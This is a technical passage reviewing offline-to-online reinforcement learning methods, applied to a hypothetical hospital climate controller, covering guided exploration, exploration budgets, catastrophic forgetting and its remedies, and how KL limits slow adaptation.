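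With a suitable guide, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. The guide may choose poor actions, but it must visit every state the best policy would visit. In a hospital, for example, the best policy might cool some rooms to 19 °C before a hot afternoon. If the old controls never went below 20 °C, the guide won't take the exploration policy to that temperature.

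Jump-Start helped most when there was little recorded data. On a simulated maze, adding it to IQL raised the final score from 32.8 to 86.7 with 100,000 recorded steps, but made almost no difference with a million. In a simulated grasping task with 20 demonstrations, it raised the success rate of another algorithm, QT-Opt, from 0% to 91%. But on a door-opening task with the full dataset, it lowered the average score from 50.2 to 28.5, although the results varied widely.

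Choosing the handover point at random in each episode worked nearly as well by the end of training as moving it gradually. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that the benefit may come mostly from the states the guide reaches, and less from the gradual schedule. But these results measure learning speed and final performance, and a hospital has another reason to hand over control gradually. A random schedule could put an untested policy in control for most of a day in its first week.

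Wang and colleagues adapted Jump-Start to prevent early falls in performance, using InAC as the guide and SAC as the exploration policy. Their first version reduced the guide's share when recent returns were no more than a set tolerance below the previous best. No single tolerance worked well, because near-optimal starting policies needed a smaller one than mediocre policies did. Fixed schedules did not reliably prevent falls either.

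Automatic Jump Start (AJS) removes the tolerance by using *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's return from data that other policies generated. AJS trains a separate critic whose target is

reward + γ × estimated value of the next action under the combined policy

and averages its estimates over recorded starting states. This varies less than an average of a few live returns. Before live updating, AJS estimates the pretrained policy's return in this way. After each episode, it estimates the combined policy's return. If the new estimate is at least as high, it shortens the guide's share by 2T/j steps, where T is the length of an episode and j is the planned number of episodes. The guide also keeps learning with InAC's cautious updates.

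If the hospital treated each day as an episode and planned for a year, the exploration policy's time in control could grow each day by at most about eight minutes, so a complete handover would take at least six months.

Wang and colleagues tested AJS on three simulated robots with three datasets each, using default settings and 15 runs per combination. On average, AJS's final improvement was similar to SAC's, but its performance fell far less along the way. With InAC on its own, performance fell slightly less than with AJS but also improved less. Performance also fell less with the versions of Jump-Start that lacked off-policy evaluation, but their final performance was significantly lower.

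AJS also adjusted exploration to the quality of the pretrained policy. In sample runs with the simulated runner, it handed control to the exploration policy quickly when the pretrained policy was mediocre. When the pretrained policy was near-optimal, the exploration policy settled at fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each episode.

A hospital would still need to change the method. In the published procedure, the exploration policy's share never shrinks, so a poor result stops further handover but doesn't return control to the guide. AJS evaluates only the current share before extending it, so the exploration policy takes over new steps without a prior check on those steps. The evaluation also relies on a learned critic, which, like any other, can be wrong about unrecorded states.

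Another problem is that exploration comes last in each episode. Wang and colleagues argue that late exploration does little harm because few steps remain for it to affect. This is true in a simulation that resets, but a building does not reset, and a ward that is too warm at midnight is still too warm the next morning. In a building, it would be safer for the trusted policy to take over after exploration, with enough time to repair any damage.

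### Setting a budget for lost return

With an *exploration budget*, the controller explores until its losses reach a set limit, and then a trusted baseline policy takes over. The idea comes from bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are uncertain. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. Methods for this problem check before each decision whether the reward earned so far could make up for a poor result, and choose the baseline if it couldn't.

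The long-run loss from exploring cautiously can be small. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) proves that, in its setting, the extra loss from being conservative does not grow with time. This extra loss is larger when the constraint is stricter and smaller when the baseline is already close to the best option.

However, a budget based on the total so far can allow a very bad day. Suppose the hospital's baseline earns 200 points a day and the controller must keep its total within 5% of the baseline's. After following the baseline for 17 days, the controller has 3,400 points. The baseline's total would be 3,600 by the end of day 18, so the controller needs only 3,420. It could earn just 20 points that day, a fall of 90%, without breaking the rule.

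Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, close this loophole by giving each episode its own budget, η. They require that, with high probability,

sum over the episode of max[V(s) − Q(s, a), 0] ≤ η

Here V(s) is the baseline's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a once in that state and then following the baseline. Only losses count, so a good action can't offset an earlier bad one. The baseline also improves as data arrive, so the standard gets stricter.

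The true values are unknown, so the method uses a high estimate of V and a low estimate of Q. It switches to the baseline once the estimated losses exceed η/2. The other half of the budget covers the action that pushed the losses past η/2. If η is 10 points and each trial could lose 2, the controller switches after its third trial, having lost at most 6 points. The guarantee assumes that no single action can lose more than η/2. Shutting off the ventilation could easily lose more, so the hospital would have to block it separately.

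If the controller explored every morning until the budget ran out, it would never learn about afternoons. Xu and colleagues' method records the state in which exploration stopped. In a later episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again and then resumes exploring. Joined together, the exploratory segments provide the same information as one full episode of exploration.

This requires every policy to be able to reach every state, on average within half an episode. A hospital can't produce a heatwave or a chiller failure within 12 hours. The bound on the total reward lost while learning also contains the cube of the number of decisions per episode, so with 288 decisions a day it is far larger than all the reward available in a year.

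Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated sepsis treatment based on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The policies chose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and each episode represented one patient. One comparison method explored without a limit, and another had a limit on the average over all patients. Xu and colleagues' method learned about as fast as the other two and stayed within its limit most of the time, though some simulated patients still received worse treatment than the limit allowed. The other two methods broke the same limit significantly more often.

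In a simulation of HIV treatment, the method used neural networks, so its formal guarantee no longer applied. It again broke the limit much less often than ordinary Q-learning. Its best return was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the budget, compared with 3.82 million for Q-learning and 3.75 million for CQL. The uncertainties overlap, so caution did not clearly lower the return here, but the method also had no clear advantage over CQL.

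Another option is to apply the check before a policy runs. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) estimates each candidate's return from existing data and deploys only those that satisfy the constraint. This works only if the data are varied enough, so in practice the baseline has to explore a little. A hospital whose old controls always responded the same way would have too little evidence to approve a different policy.

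### What a controller loses without exploration

That difficulty is also the strongest argument for exploring. A controller that always takes the action it rates highest will try the actions it overrates, and so correct those errors. But if the critic rates holding the setpoint at 50 and relaxing it at 45, when relaxing is actually worth 52, the controller will keep holding. The underestimate can last indefinitely, even with years of live data.

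Finding a small improvement also takes repeated trials. Suppose holding is known to be worth 50, while relaxing is worth 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between individual results. The controller needs about 100 trials of relaxing before the difference is twice the standard error. That takes about a week at 14 trials a day, but more than three months at one a day, and by then the weather and the equipment may have changed.

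Wang and colleagues argue that preventing all visits to new states is undesirable. Making InAC less random reduced its falls slightly but its final improvement significantly. AJS lost much less of its improvement after the same change, because its SAC policy continued to explore.

### When early exploration is defensible

Early exploration is easiest to justify when the starting policy is poor. If the old controls often leave rooms uncomfortable, keeping them also harms people, and trying a new action puts less performance at risk. Early exploration is also reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with a simulator, an empty building or a test robot that someone can pick up.

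In a hospital, exploration could begin in offices before the wards. After the warm-up, the controller could move an office setpoint by half a degree and hold it for an hour, since a five-minute change would have little measurable effect in a building that stores heat. Staff could limit how much the controller explores each day, return control to the pretrained policy well before the offices fill, and block actions such as shutting off ventilation.

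Good results in the offices would justify small trials in the wards, although they wouldn't show how patients' rooms respond. A heatwave would be a bad time to start, because the critic would be at its least reliable and the wards would have little spare cooling capacity to recover from a mistake. Data from a heatwave would still be valuable, since the records may contain few hot days.

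## Which earlier skills does live updating erase, and how can they be kept?

Live updating mainly erases skills that the controller has stopped using. A hospital controller that keeps learning through a mild spring can lose its response to heatwaves, and its daily returns may keep rising until the first hot week of summer. This loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Like critic errors, it can make a pretrained policy collapse early. The most direct remedy is to keep examples of situations the controller no longer encounters and penalise any change in the policy's response to them.

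### How learning in one situation changes behaviour in another

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update for one state also changes what it does in others and can erase earlier skills. A policy that stored a separate rule for every state would not forget, because an update to one rule would leave the others alone.

Suppose a very small policy decides each morning whether to cool a ward ahead of the afternoon. Its log-odds of pre-cooling are

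b + w × x

where x is −0.1 on a mild day and +0.1 on a hot one. With b at 2 and w at 20, the policy pre-cools on 98% of hot days and 50% of mild days. Pre-cooling on a mild day wastes energy, so live updating in spring reduces that 50% to 2%. Every learning step on a mild day moves b and w in a fixed proportion, and by the end b has fallen to −1.96 while w has risen only to 20.4. The policy now pre-cools on just 52% of hot days, although it hasn't met a hot day since it went live.

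How much a policy forgets depends on how different the inputs are. Each policy in the table starts at the same percentages and receives the same change on mild days.

| Input on mild and hot days | Pre-cooling on hot days, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and +0.1 | 98% | 52% |
| −0.5 and +0.5 | 98% | 83% |
| −1 and +1 | 98% | 98% |

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found the same pattern with a policy of this form. Their agent walks along a line to fetch an apple and then walks back, and they pretrained it only on the return trip. It forgot more when the inputs for the two trips were more alike, and also when the apple was further away, because it then took longer to reach the part of the task it already knew.

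### Close and far states

Most research on forgetting tests whether a network can still do an old task after learning a new one. Wołczyk and colleagues study a case in which forgetting hurts performance on the new task. They divide the new task's states into *close* states, which the agent visits often from the start, and *far* states, which it can reach only by passing through the close ones. While the agent learns in the close states, its behaviour in the far states gets worse, and it collects no data there to correct this.

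This can happen in two ways. In a *state coverage gap*, the pretrained policy acts well in the far states but has never learned to act in the close ones. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. It acts reasonably everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states.

In a hospital, ordinary days are the close states, and heatwaves and chiller failures are the far ones, although the weather separates them more than the controller's skill does. A policy trained to imitate several years of the old controls' actions would face something like an imperfect cloning gap. If engineers pretrained the policy only on summer records and switched it on in January, it would face a state coverage gap.

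Forgetting can also stop a policy from ever becoming good. One of Wołczyk and colleagues' examples has two states. The agent earns a point for each step on which it enters the second state or stays there, loses a point when it leaves, and earns nothing while it stays in the first. The policy has a single parameter, θ. The agent moves from the first state to the second with probability θ and stays in the second with probability 2|θ − 0.5|.

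At θ = 0, the agent would stay in the second state permanently if it got there, but it never goes there. Raising θ makes the agent go there more often but also makes it less likely to stay. With gamma at 0.9, learning stops at θ = 0.11, where the return is 2.22. The best policy, at θ = 1, has a return of 10, but reaching it by gradual changes to θ would mean passing through worse policies first.

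### What three pretrained policies lost

Wołczyk and colleagues tested live updating on two video games and a simulated robot arm. One of the games, NetHack, generates new dungeon levels for every run, so a player needs general skills. The policy was pretrained to imitate 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored 5,218 points on average but rarely left the first level, which made this a case of imperfect cloning. After live updating with a version of PPO, its score fell 88% to 647, below the 776 scored by a network trained from scratch.

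An untrained critic doesn't explain this collapse, because Wołczyk and colleagues had trained the critic for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before live updating began.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms full of traps, a pretrained policy had learned to play from the seventh room onwards. Live updating then started it in the first room, which created a state coverage gap. While the policy learned the early rooms, its success rate in the seventh dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the policy reached that room again, but never returned to its original level.

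The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall in one episode. Its pretrained policy had learned only the last two tasks and always succeeded at them. After 100,000 steps of live updating, its success rate at the wall task was zero. By the end of training, the policy did no better than one that had started from scratch.

The robot's network had a separate output layer for each job, so learning to hammer could not directly alter the wall job's output layer. The damage must have come from the layers shared by all the jobs. Forgetting also occurred in larger networks, and it got worse when there were more close states to learn first.

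### Four ways to keep a skill

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) holds the weights near their pretrained values. It adds this penalty to the training objective:

Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value and Fᵢ measures how strongly it affects the policy. The Fᵢ values are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, which TRPO uses to estimate the KL divergence caused by a small weight change. EWC therefore approximates a KL penalty on the old states without storing them. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further from their pretrained values, and it ignores interactions between weights.

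*Behavioural cloning*, in the form used here, holds the policy's actions fixed on stored states. The penalty is the average over those states of

KL(pretrained policy, current policy)

*Kickstarting* uses the same formula but averages it over the states that the current policy visits. Both penalties put the pretrained policy first in the formula, so they are largest when the current policy drops actions that the pretrained one often took.

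*Replay* keeps old data in the training set. For the robot arm, 10,000 samples from the jobs it was pretrained on permanently made up a tenth of the stored data. Replay suits algorithms that can learn from off-policy data, such as SAC. Wołczyk and colleagues did not use it in the two games, where they trained with PPO, which needs on-policy data.

The pre-cooling policy shows how these remedies differ. Setting b to 0 and w to 40 makes the policy pre-cool on 98% of hot days and 2% of mild ones, which is the right behaviour on both. A behavioural cloning penalty on stored hot days is zero for this change, because the policy treats hot days exactly as before, but EWC still penalises it because both weights have moved.

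| Method | What it holds fixed | What engineers must store | NetHack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 647 |
| EWC | Important weights | Old weights and their importance | 3,976 |
| Behavioural cloning | Actions on stored states | States and the actions to keep | 7,610 |
| Kickstarting | Actions on currently visited states | The pretrained network | 10,588 |

Kickstarting doubled the pretrained policy's score and gave the best result for any neural network on this version of the game. But scores in individual games ranged from about 1,000 to 50,000 points, and many were poor despite the improved average. The runs with a remedy also switched off PPO's bonus for random actions, so the remedies may not account for the whole gain over plain live updating.

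The ranking changed in the other two tests. With behavioural cloning, the robot arm completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts. Replay came second and EWC third. In Montezuma's Revenge, behavioural cloning and EWC both kept the success rate in the seventh room stable, and behavioural cloning also led to faster learning and a higher return than plain live updating. Kickstarting failed completely in both tests.

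### Why kickstarting won one test and failed the others

In NetHack, the pretrained policy had imitated a strong player throughout the game, so its actions were a useful guide wherever the agent went. The penalty for departing from that policy still applied when the agent reached new levels deeper in the dungeon. It halved about every 35,000 training steps, which left the agent increasingly free to improve on the original policy.

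Under a state coverage gap, kickstarting constrains the agent in the wrong states. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began in rooms the pretrained policy had not been trained on. Kickstarting tied it to that policy's meaningless actions there, where it had to learn something new. The penalty also didn't preserve its skill in the seventh room, because the agent wasn't visiting that room. Behavioural cloning left the agent free to learn in the early rooms and kept training it on the later ones.

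Even in NetHack, kickstarting did not keep every skill. Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend entered Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle level that gives no immediate reward but leads to valuable equipment, and let each agent continue from there. The kickstarted agent had trouble keeping this skill because its early games never reached the puzzle. Behavioural cloning preserved it better because the stored games included correct solutions.

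A KL penalty therefore protects a policy only in the states where engineers compute it. The same is true of a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which a hospital might use to limit drift. If the penalty covers only the current month's data, it is a form of kickstarting, and it can hold the setpoints steady on mild days while the response to a heatwave changes without limit.

### Forgetting in language models

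Three recent studies examine whether reinforcement learning itself protects old skills. Most of their experiments compare it with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a language model to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones, so its training data are on-policy.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in simulation. For each method, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. With GRPO, performance on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but made old ones substantially worse.

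Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(base model, trained model), measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A curve fitted to the language-model results explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The figure was 96% in a small experiment in which a network first learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. The researchers then trained it only to label digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Afterwards, they tested whether it could still recognise the clothing.

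This freedom explains why the two methods can differ. Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 a 40% chance of being a 4, 20% of being a 6 and 40% of being odd. It can become fully correct either by dropping the odd answers and keeping the other two in proportion, at 67% and 33%, or by always answering 6. KL(new, base) is 0.51 for the first change and 1.61 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first, because it raises the probability of correct answers that the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whichever answers its labels specify.

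When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that kept KL as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The reduced forgetting therefore seems to come from staying close to the base model, which reinforcement learning encouraged even though none of its runs used a KL penalty.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested skills they hadn't trained, including refusing harmful requests. Models trained with GRPO usually improved as much on the new task as those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and lost less of their other skills. A KL penalty made little difference to this trade-off, except for the Llama models on following instructions.

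Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning still caused forgetting when the answers came from the model's original version, but caused much less when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions. This suggests that slightly out-of-date data can still protect old skills, which could save compute.

Their simulations show that the advantage is not universal. They represented the old and new skills as two bell curves and measured how much of the old skill a policy lost while learning 90% of the new one. A policy with a single bell curve lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old skill when it learned from its own samples, and 0.64 when it imitated the target. A policy with two bell curves lost 0.12 when it imitated the target, but kept the old skill largely intact when it learned from its own samples. Setpoint policies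 often use a single bell curve, but they can use a different one in each state, so this simulation is only loosely relevant to a hospital.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in a row: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. After each task, they retested the models on all the earlier ones. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their own method.

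| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end | Path-finding, just after learning it | Path-finding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 15.3% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 85.9% | 43.2% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 83.6% | 73.7% |

With GSPO, the model lost half its path-finding accuracy over three further tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, and that it holds back learning. Their results are more favorable to the penalty than this conclusion suggests. It reduced the average loss from 10.9 points to 6.5 and raised the final accuracy. It also reduced the loss in a smaller model, but that model learned so much less that its final accuracy was about 2 points lower than without the penalty.

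They argue that the KL divergence that matters is the one on earlier tasks, and prove that

loss on an earlier task ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the number of tokens in an answer, and KL is the average KL divergence per token between the model that had just learned the task and the current model, measured on that task's questions. The proof adds up the KL over the tokens and applies Pinsker's inequality, as in Achiam's bound. For answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the bound rules out nothing once the KL passes about 0.001 per token. The bound shows where to measure a change but gives little idea of how large a change is safe.

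Developers often can't keep old training data, so CPO protects weights instead. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most (2.5% of the weights in this model) and penalises further changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random brought almost no benefit.

### How far the three studies conflict

Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues show that a model learning one new task forgets less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with the finding by Luo, Wang and colleagues that a model trained with reinforcement learning can still forget a great deal over several tasks. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is unfair because they trained the supervised models to answer directly, while the reinforcement-learning models reasoned step by step. They also say that *RL's Razor* attributes part of its result to GRPO's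 KL penalty, although Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

The disagreement is about which KL divergence to watch, and the pre-cooling policies help to resolve it. All three made the same change on mild days, a KL divergence of about 1.3, yet pre-cooling on hot days fell by 46 points, 15 points or not at all. For each of the first two policies, a larger change on mild days causes more forgetting, the kind of pattern Shenfeld and colleagues found. But the same KL divergence on new data can come with very different amounts of forgetting, depending on how the old and new situations are related. Luo, Wang and colleagues are therefore right that KL divergence on new data can replace a measurement on old data only when the two kinds of data are similar enough.

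Shenfeld and colleagues had good reason to measure the change on the new task, since a language model has too many old skills to test them all. A hospital has far fewer to test, so it can measure the change on old situations directly.

On-policy learning isn't enough to protect a controller's earlier skills either. Wołczyk and colleagues used PPO, which learns from on-policy data, in both of their games, and the pretrained NetHack policy still lost 88% of its score. A controller can forget less than a model trained to imitate given answers and still forget enough to let wards overheat.

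### Choosing what a hospital controller should rehearse

For a hospital, behavioural cloning on stored states is the best starting point. If engineers kept 10,000 states, as in the robot experiments, with 50 measurements each, the data would take up only a few megabytes. But 10,000 states amount to only about a month of decisions, so engineers would have to choose them carefully. Random sampling would select mostly ordinary days, which live data already cover, so heatwaves, cold spells and equipment failures should make up most of the set.

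Training on these states with a penalty for changing the response to heat can guide the policy toward an update that saves energy on mild days without changing what it does on hot days, such as the change to b = 0 and w = 40. A KL check on the same states can only reject an update that changes the response to heat.

The penalty also preserves mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these remedies can stop a poor pretrained policy from improving. If the policy responds badly to a past heatwave, engineers should leave that heatwave out of the stored data or store better actions for it, such as those an experienced operator would have chosen.

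## How much adaptation speed does caution cost?

A limit on each update also limits how fast a controller can follow a real change. Take a setpoint policy for the hospital that is a Gaussian with a sigma of 0.2 °C, updated nightly with a KL budget of 0.01. The most its mean can move in one night is

σ√(2δ) = 0.2 × √0.02 ≈ 0.028 °C

If the best setting shifts by 2 °C, the controller needs 71 updates to reach it, even when every update goes in the right direction. Raising the budget to 0.04 cuts this to 36. The setpoint is wrong by an average of 1 °C during the adjustment, which takes more than two months with the smaller budget and about five weeks with the larger one.

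The loss that Achiam's bound permits per update also grows with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles both the speed and the permitted loss. Over the whole 2 °C move, the permitted losses add up to about 100,000ε with either budget. That is far more than a controller could lose, so the total is useful only for comparing the two budgets. The smaller budget spreads the same permitted loss over twice as many nights, which gives staff more chances to notice a problem and stop.

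When the best setting moves steadily by v degrees a night, the controller can keep up only if the KL budget is at least v²/(2σ²). A shift of 2 °C over 60 days of spring requires a budget of 0.014. With 0.01, the controller is 0.3 °C behind by the end. Engineers can estimate v from previous years' records before choosing a budget. They also need to account for σ, because a controller that explores less adapts more slowly under the same budget. Halving σ to 0.1 °C doubles the 71 updates to 142.

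### Imitating the better stored actions

Cautious offline algorithms often learn much more slowly after deployment than a KL budget would allow. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) investigated why by studying BEAR, an offline method that fits a model of the recorded behaviour and keeps the policy close to it. On a simulated runner, BEAR started well but improved very slowly once it began learning online. When the constraint was loosened, performance dropped early, as it did with SAC.

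They noticed that the behaviour model fitted the data less well as live samples arrived. They argue that a constraint based on an inaccurate model becomes too conservative, because it holds the policy back from good new actions that the model has failed to learn. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and shows only that the poor fit and the slow learning occurred together.

AWAC, short for advantage-weighted actor-critic, does without the model. It treats the stored behaviour as the reference policy, so the ideal new policy multiplies each action's stored frequency by exp(A/λ), where A is its advantage and a smaller λ allows a larger change. AWAC approximates this by imitating stored actions, with more weight on the better ones. It chooses the policy π that maximises the average, over the stored data, of

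exp(A/λ) × ln π(a)

In the ward at night, relaxing the setpoint makes up 10% of the stored actions and has an advantage of +1.8, while holding it has one of −0.2. With λ at 1, the weights are 6.05 and 0.82, so the new policy relaxes it 45% of the time.

The controller adds its live actions to the stored data, so the constraint loosens as the controller learns, but only slowly in a building. If the hospital has 54,000 recorded decisions and runs the new policy for 30 days, it adds 9,000 more. Relaxing then rises from 10% to 15% of the stored decisions, and the next policy relaxes 57% of the time.

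On a simulated robot hand, AWAC learned to turn a pen in 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of robot time. Most of the other methods failed to learn two harder tasks, opening a door and moving a ball. On three physical robots, AWAC started at a reasonable level and improved steadily, while the other methods improved slowly or not at all. These robots had automatic resets, and the hospital would need 400 days to collect 120,000 samples. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint's threshold can be hard to choose.

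AWAC proved too conservative in later tests. In *PROTO* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), AWAC and two other constrained methods usually ended only slightly above the best purely offline results, or below them. The gap was widest when the records or the pretrained policy were poor. But AWAC largely prevented the early fall in performance in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so its slowness provides some protection.

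### Staying close to a recent policy

Old data need not determine where the policy may go. Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared three versions of TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC whose policy gives a single action in each state. Plain TD3 has no limit on policy changes. TD3-BC penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the stored one. Their own method, TD3-C, maximises the critic's value subject to

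average of (policy's action − recent policy's action)² ≤ ε

The "recent policy" is a copy that moves 0.5% of the way towards the current policy at each update. For Gaussian policies with a fixed sigma, this is a limit on KL divergence.

They pretrained every policy with TD3-BC and then ran 200,000 live steps, ten times for each combination. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale where an expert scores 100, for policies pretrained on records from mediocre controllers.

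| Simulated robot | TD3 (no limit) | TD3-C (recent policy) | TD3-BC (stored actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | +22.7 | +18.9 | +1.8 |
| Hopper | +33.7 | +30.8 | +3.0 |
| Two-legged walker | +1.2 | −0.4 | +3.8 |
| Four-legged walker | +9.9 | +10.6 | +9.5 |

TD3-C kept most of plain TD3's gains on the runner and the hopper, while TD3-BC lost almost all of them. Results for the two-legged walker varied too much between runs to rank the methods. The learning curves, unlike the final scores, show that plain TD3 often collapsed as soon as live updating began. TD3-C was steadier but still collapsed on the four-legged walker. Luo, Kay and colleagues attribute the collapses to filling the live data store with old records, which leaves too few new samples to correct the critic promptly.

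Without the old records, TD3-BC gained 20.0 points on that robot, compared with 5.2 for TD3-C and a loss of 7.6 for TD3. On six of the eight datasets, TD3-BC trained without the old records matched or beat plain TD3 trained with them. Imitation seems to have been slow mainly because the actions it imitated were out of date. This is a reason for a hospital not to keep imitating its old records indefinitely, but not a reason to delete them, since other methods collapsed without them.

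This kind of limit controls adaptation speed only if the number of updates is also fixed. The experiments set ε to 0.00001. On a scale where −1 to 1 represents 20 to 24 °C, that keeps the policy within about 0.006 °C of its recent copy, so a 2 °C shift takes roughly 63,000 updates. The hospital would need seven months with one update per decision, or about a week with the 10,000 updates a night that Ali and colleagues planned for their valves.

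### Moving the reference

PROTO applies the same idea through a penalty. At each update, it chooses the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α KL(π, previous policy)

The pretrained policy is the first reference. Li and colleagues prove that, after k updates, the values of PROTO's policy differ from the best possible values by at most

[2/(1 − γ)] × average critic error + [4/(1 − γ)] × v/(k + 1)

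where v is roughly the largest possible return. Critic errors that vary from one update to the next can cancel in the average, whereas a fixed reference can leave a permanent gap if it rules out the best policy. But errors that always point the same way don't cancel, and the second term falls slowly. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it exceeds the largest possible return for the first 400 updates, which is more than a year of nightly training. The experiments also used a slower-moving reference and gradually reduced α, and the proof covers neither change.

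On simulated walking, maze and robot-hand tasks, PROTO did better overall than an otherwise identical version with a fixed reference. In the mazes, it reached the goal about as often as the other methods but in fewer steps. However, in tests by Wang and colleagues, PROTO's performance still fell when it started from a near-optimal policy, so the claim that it is stable needs qualification.

A moving reference can also make a controller slow to adapt when conditions change. If relaxing the ward's setpoint is worth 2 points more than holding it and α is 10, each update adds 0.2 to the log-odds of relaxing. Starting from a 10% probability of relaxing, the controller almost always relaxes after 50 updates. If holding then becomes better by 2 points, the probability of relaxing takes 40 more updates to fall below 50%, even with a perfect critic. With a fixed reference and α at 0.5, the probability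 would drop from 86% to 0.2% as soon as the critic was right. The fixed reference responds faster here because earlier updates don't affect the current policy.

### Letting the return set the limit

A constraint of constant strength has to work both early and late in deployment. In *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Boney and colleagues, 2022), no single strength worked on every task. Removing the penalty for departing from stored actions worked well for a simulated hopper pretrained on random behaviour, but performance collapsed immediately when the pretraining data came from better behaviour. Keeping the full penalty prevented sudden drops in performance but made learning very slow.

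Their method changes the penalty's weight, α, after every episode by

K_P × (average return − target return) + K_D × max(0, average return − latest return)

and keeps α between zero and its pretraining value. The first term loosens the constraint while the average is below the target. The second tightens it after a bad episode. K_P and K_D set the speed of each response.

Suppose the hospital uses one-day episodes, with a target of 1.05, a recent average of 0.90, K_P = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. A day at the average lowers α by 0.0015. A day at 0.60 raises it by 0.0285, which undoes the loosening from 19 average days.

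In 12 simulated locomotion tests, the full method, which also used ten critics, matched or beat AWAC and the other methods. On four robot-hand tasks, the same learner collapsed immediately without the adaptive penalty but not with it. Zhao and colleagues ran each of these tasks only three times and had to multiply the starting penalty and both speed settings by 20. When they later compared two ways of setting the target, the higher target loosened the constraint faster and made one hopper task less stable.

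Luo, Kay and colleagues' TD3-BC results support the premise that adaptation can be too slow under a constant imitation penalty, but the researchers didn't test the adaptive rule. The rule's main weakness in a hospital is that it responds to a fall in the return without identifying the cause. A heatwave lowers the return under any policy, so the rule would pull the controller back towards stored actions just when it might need new ones. If an ageing chiller put the target permanently out of reach, the first term would keep loosening the constraint on every ordinary day, whether or not the policy could still improve.

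### Raising the KL budget over time

A 2026 method adjusts its penalty by measuring KL divergence, which is less ambiguous than a fall in return. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, train flow policies, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. Their budget limits the total distance from a fixed pretrained policy, measured over all of those steps. After each update, the penalty weight becomes

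max[0, old weight + η × (measured KL − budget)]

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. It acts inside the process that generates each action, where a higher weight weakens the critic's influence. On ten tasks with a budget of 0.5, the measured KL was off by 5% on average. An ordinary penalty with the same adjustment rule let the policy drift well over budget on two robot-arm tasks, because a strong signal from the critic could outweigh it.

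Accurate control makes it practical to change the budget during training. Dong and colleagues used a budget of 0.5 to train a simulated four-legged robot offline to cross a very large maze. They then compared three budgets for live learning.

| Budget during live learning | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5, unchanged | Improved much more slowly |
| 3.0 | Reached about 98% success quickly |
| 4.0 | Results varied substantially |

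They explain that the robot had to explore beyond its recorded data, and the tight budget limited how far it could go. The result is good evidence that a budget suited to offline training can be too small for live learning. It doesn't show that 3.0 is safe in general, because it comes from a single task, which they had also used to tune the method, and failed attempts in a simulated maze do no harm.

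In a wider test on ten kinds of task, smaller budgets consistently slowed live adaptation. Tight budgets still gave the best results on five of the ten, while results on one large puzzle kept improving as the budget grew. A budget of 0.5 for all 50 tasks gave a success rate of 63% after offline training, compared with 68% for budgets tuned to each kind of task. Almost all of the difference came from the large puzzle.

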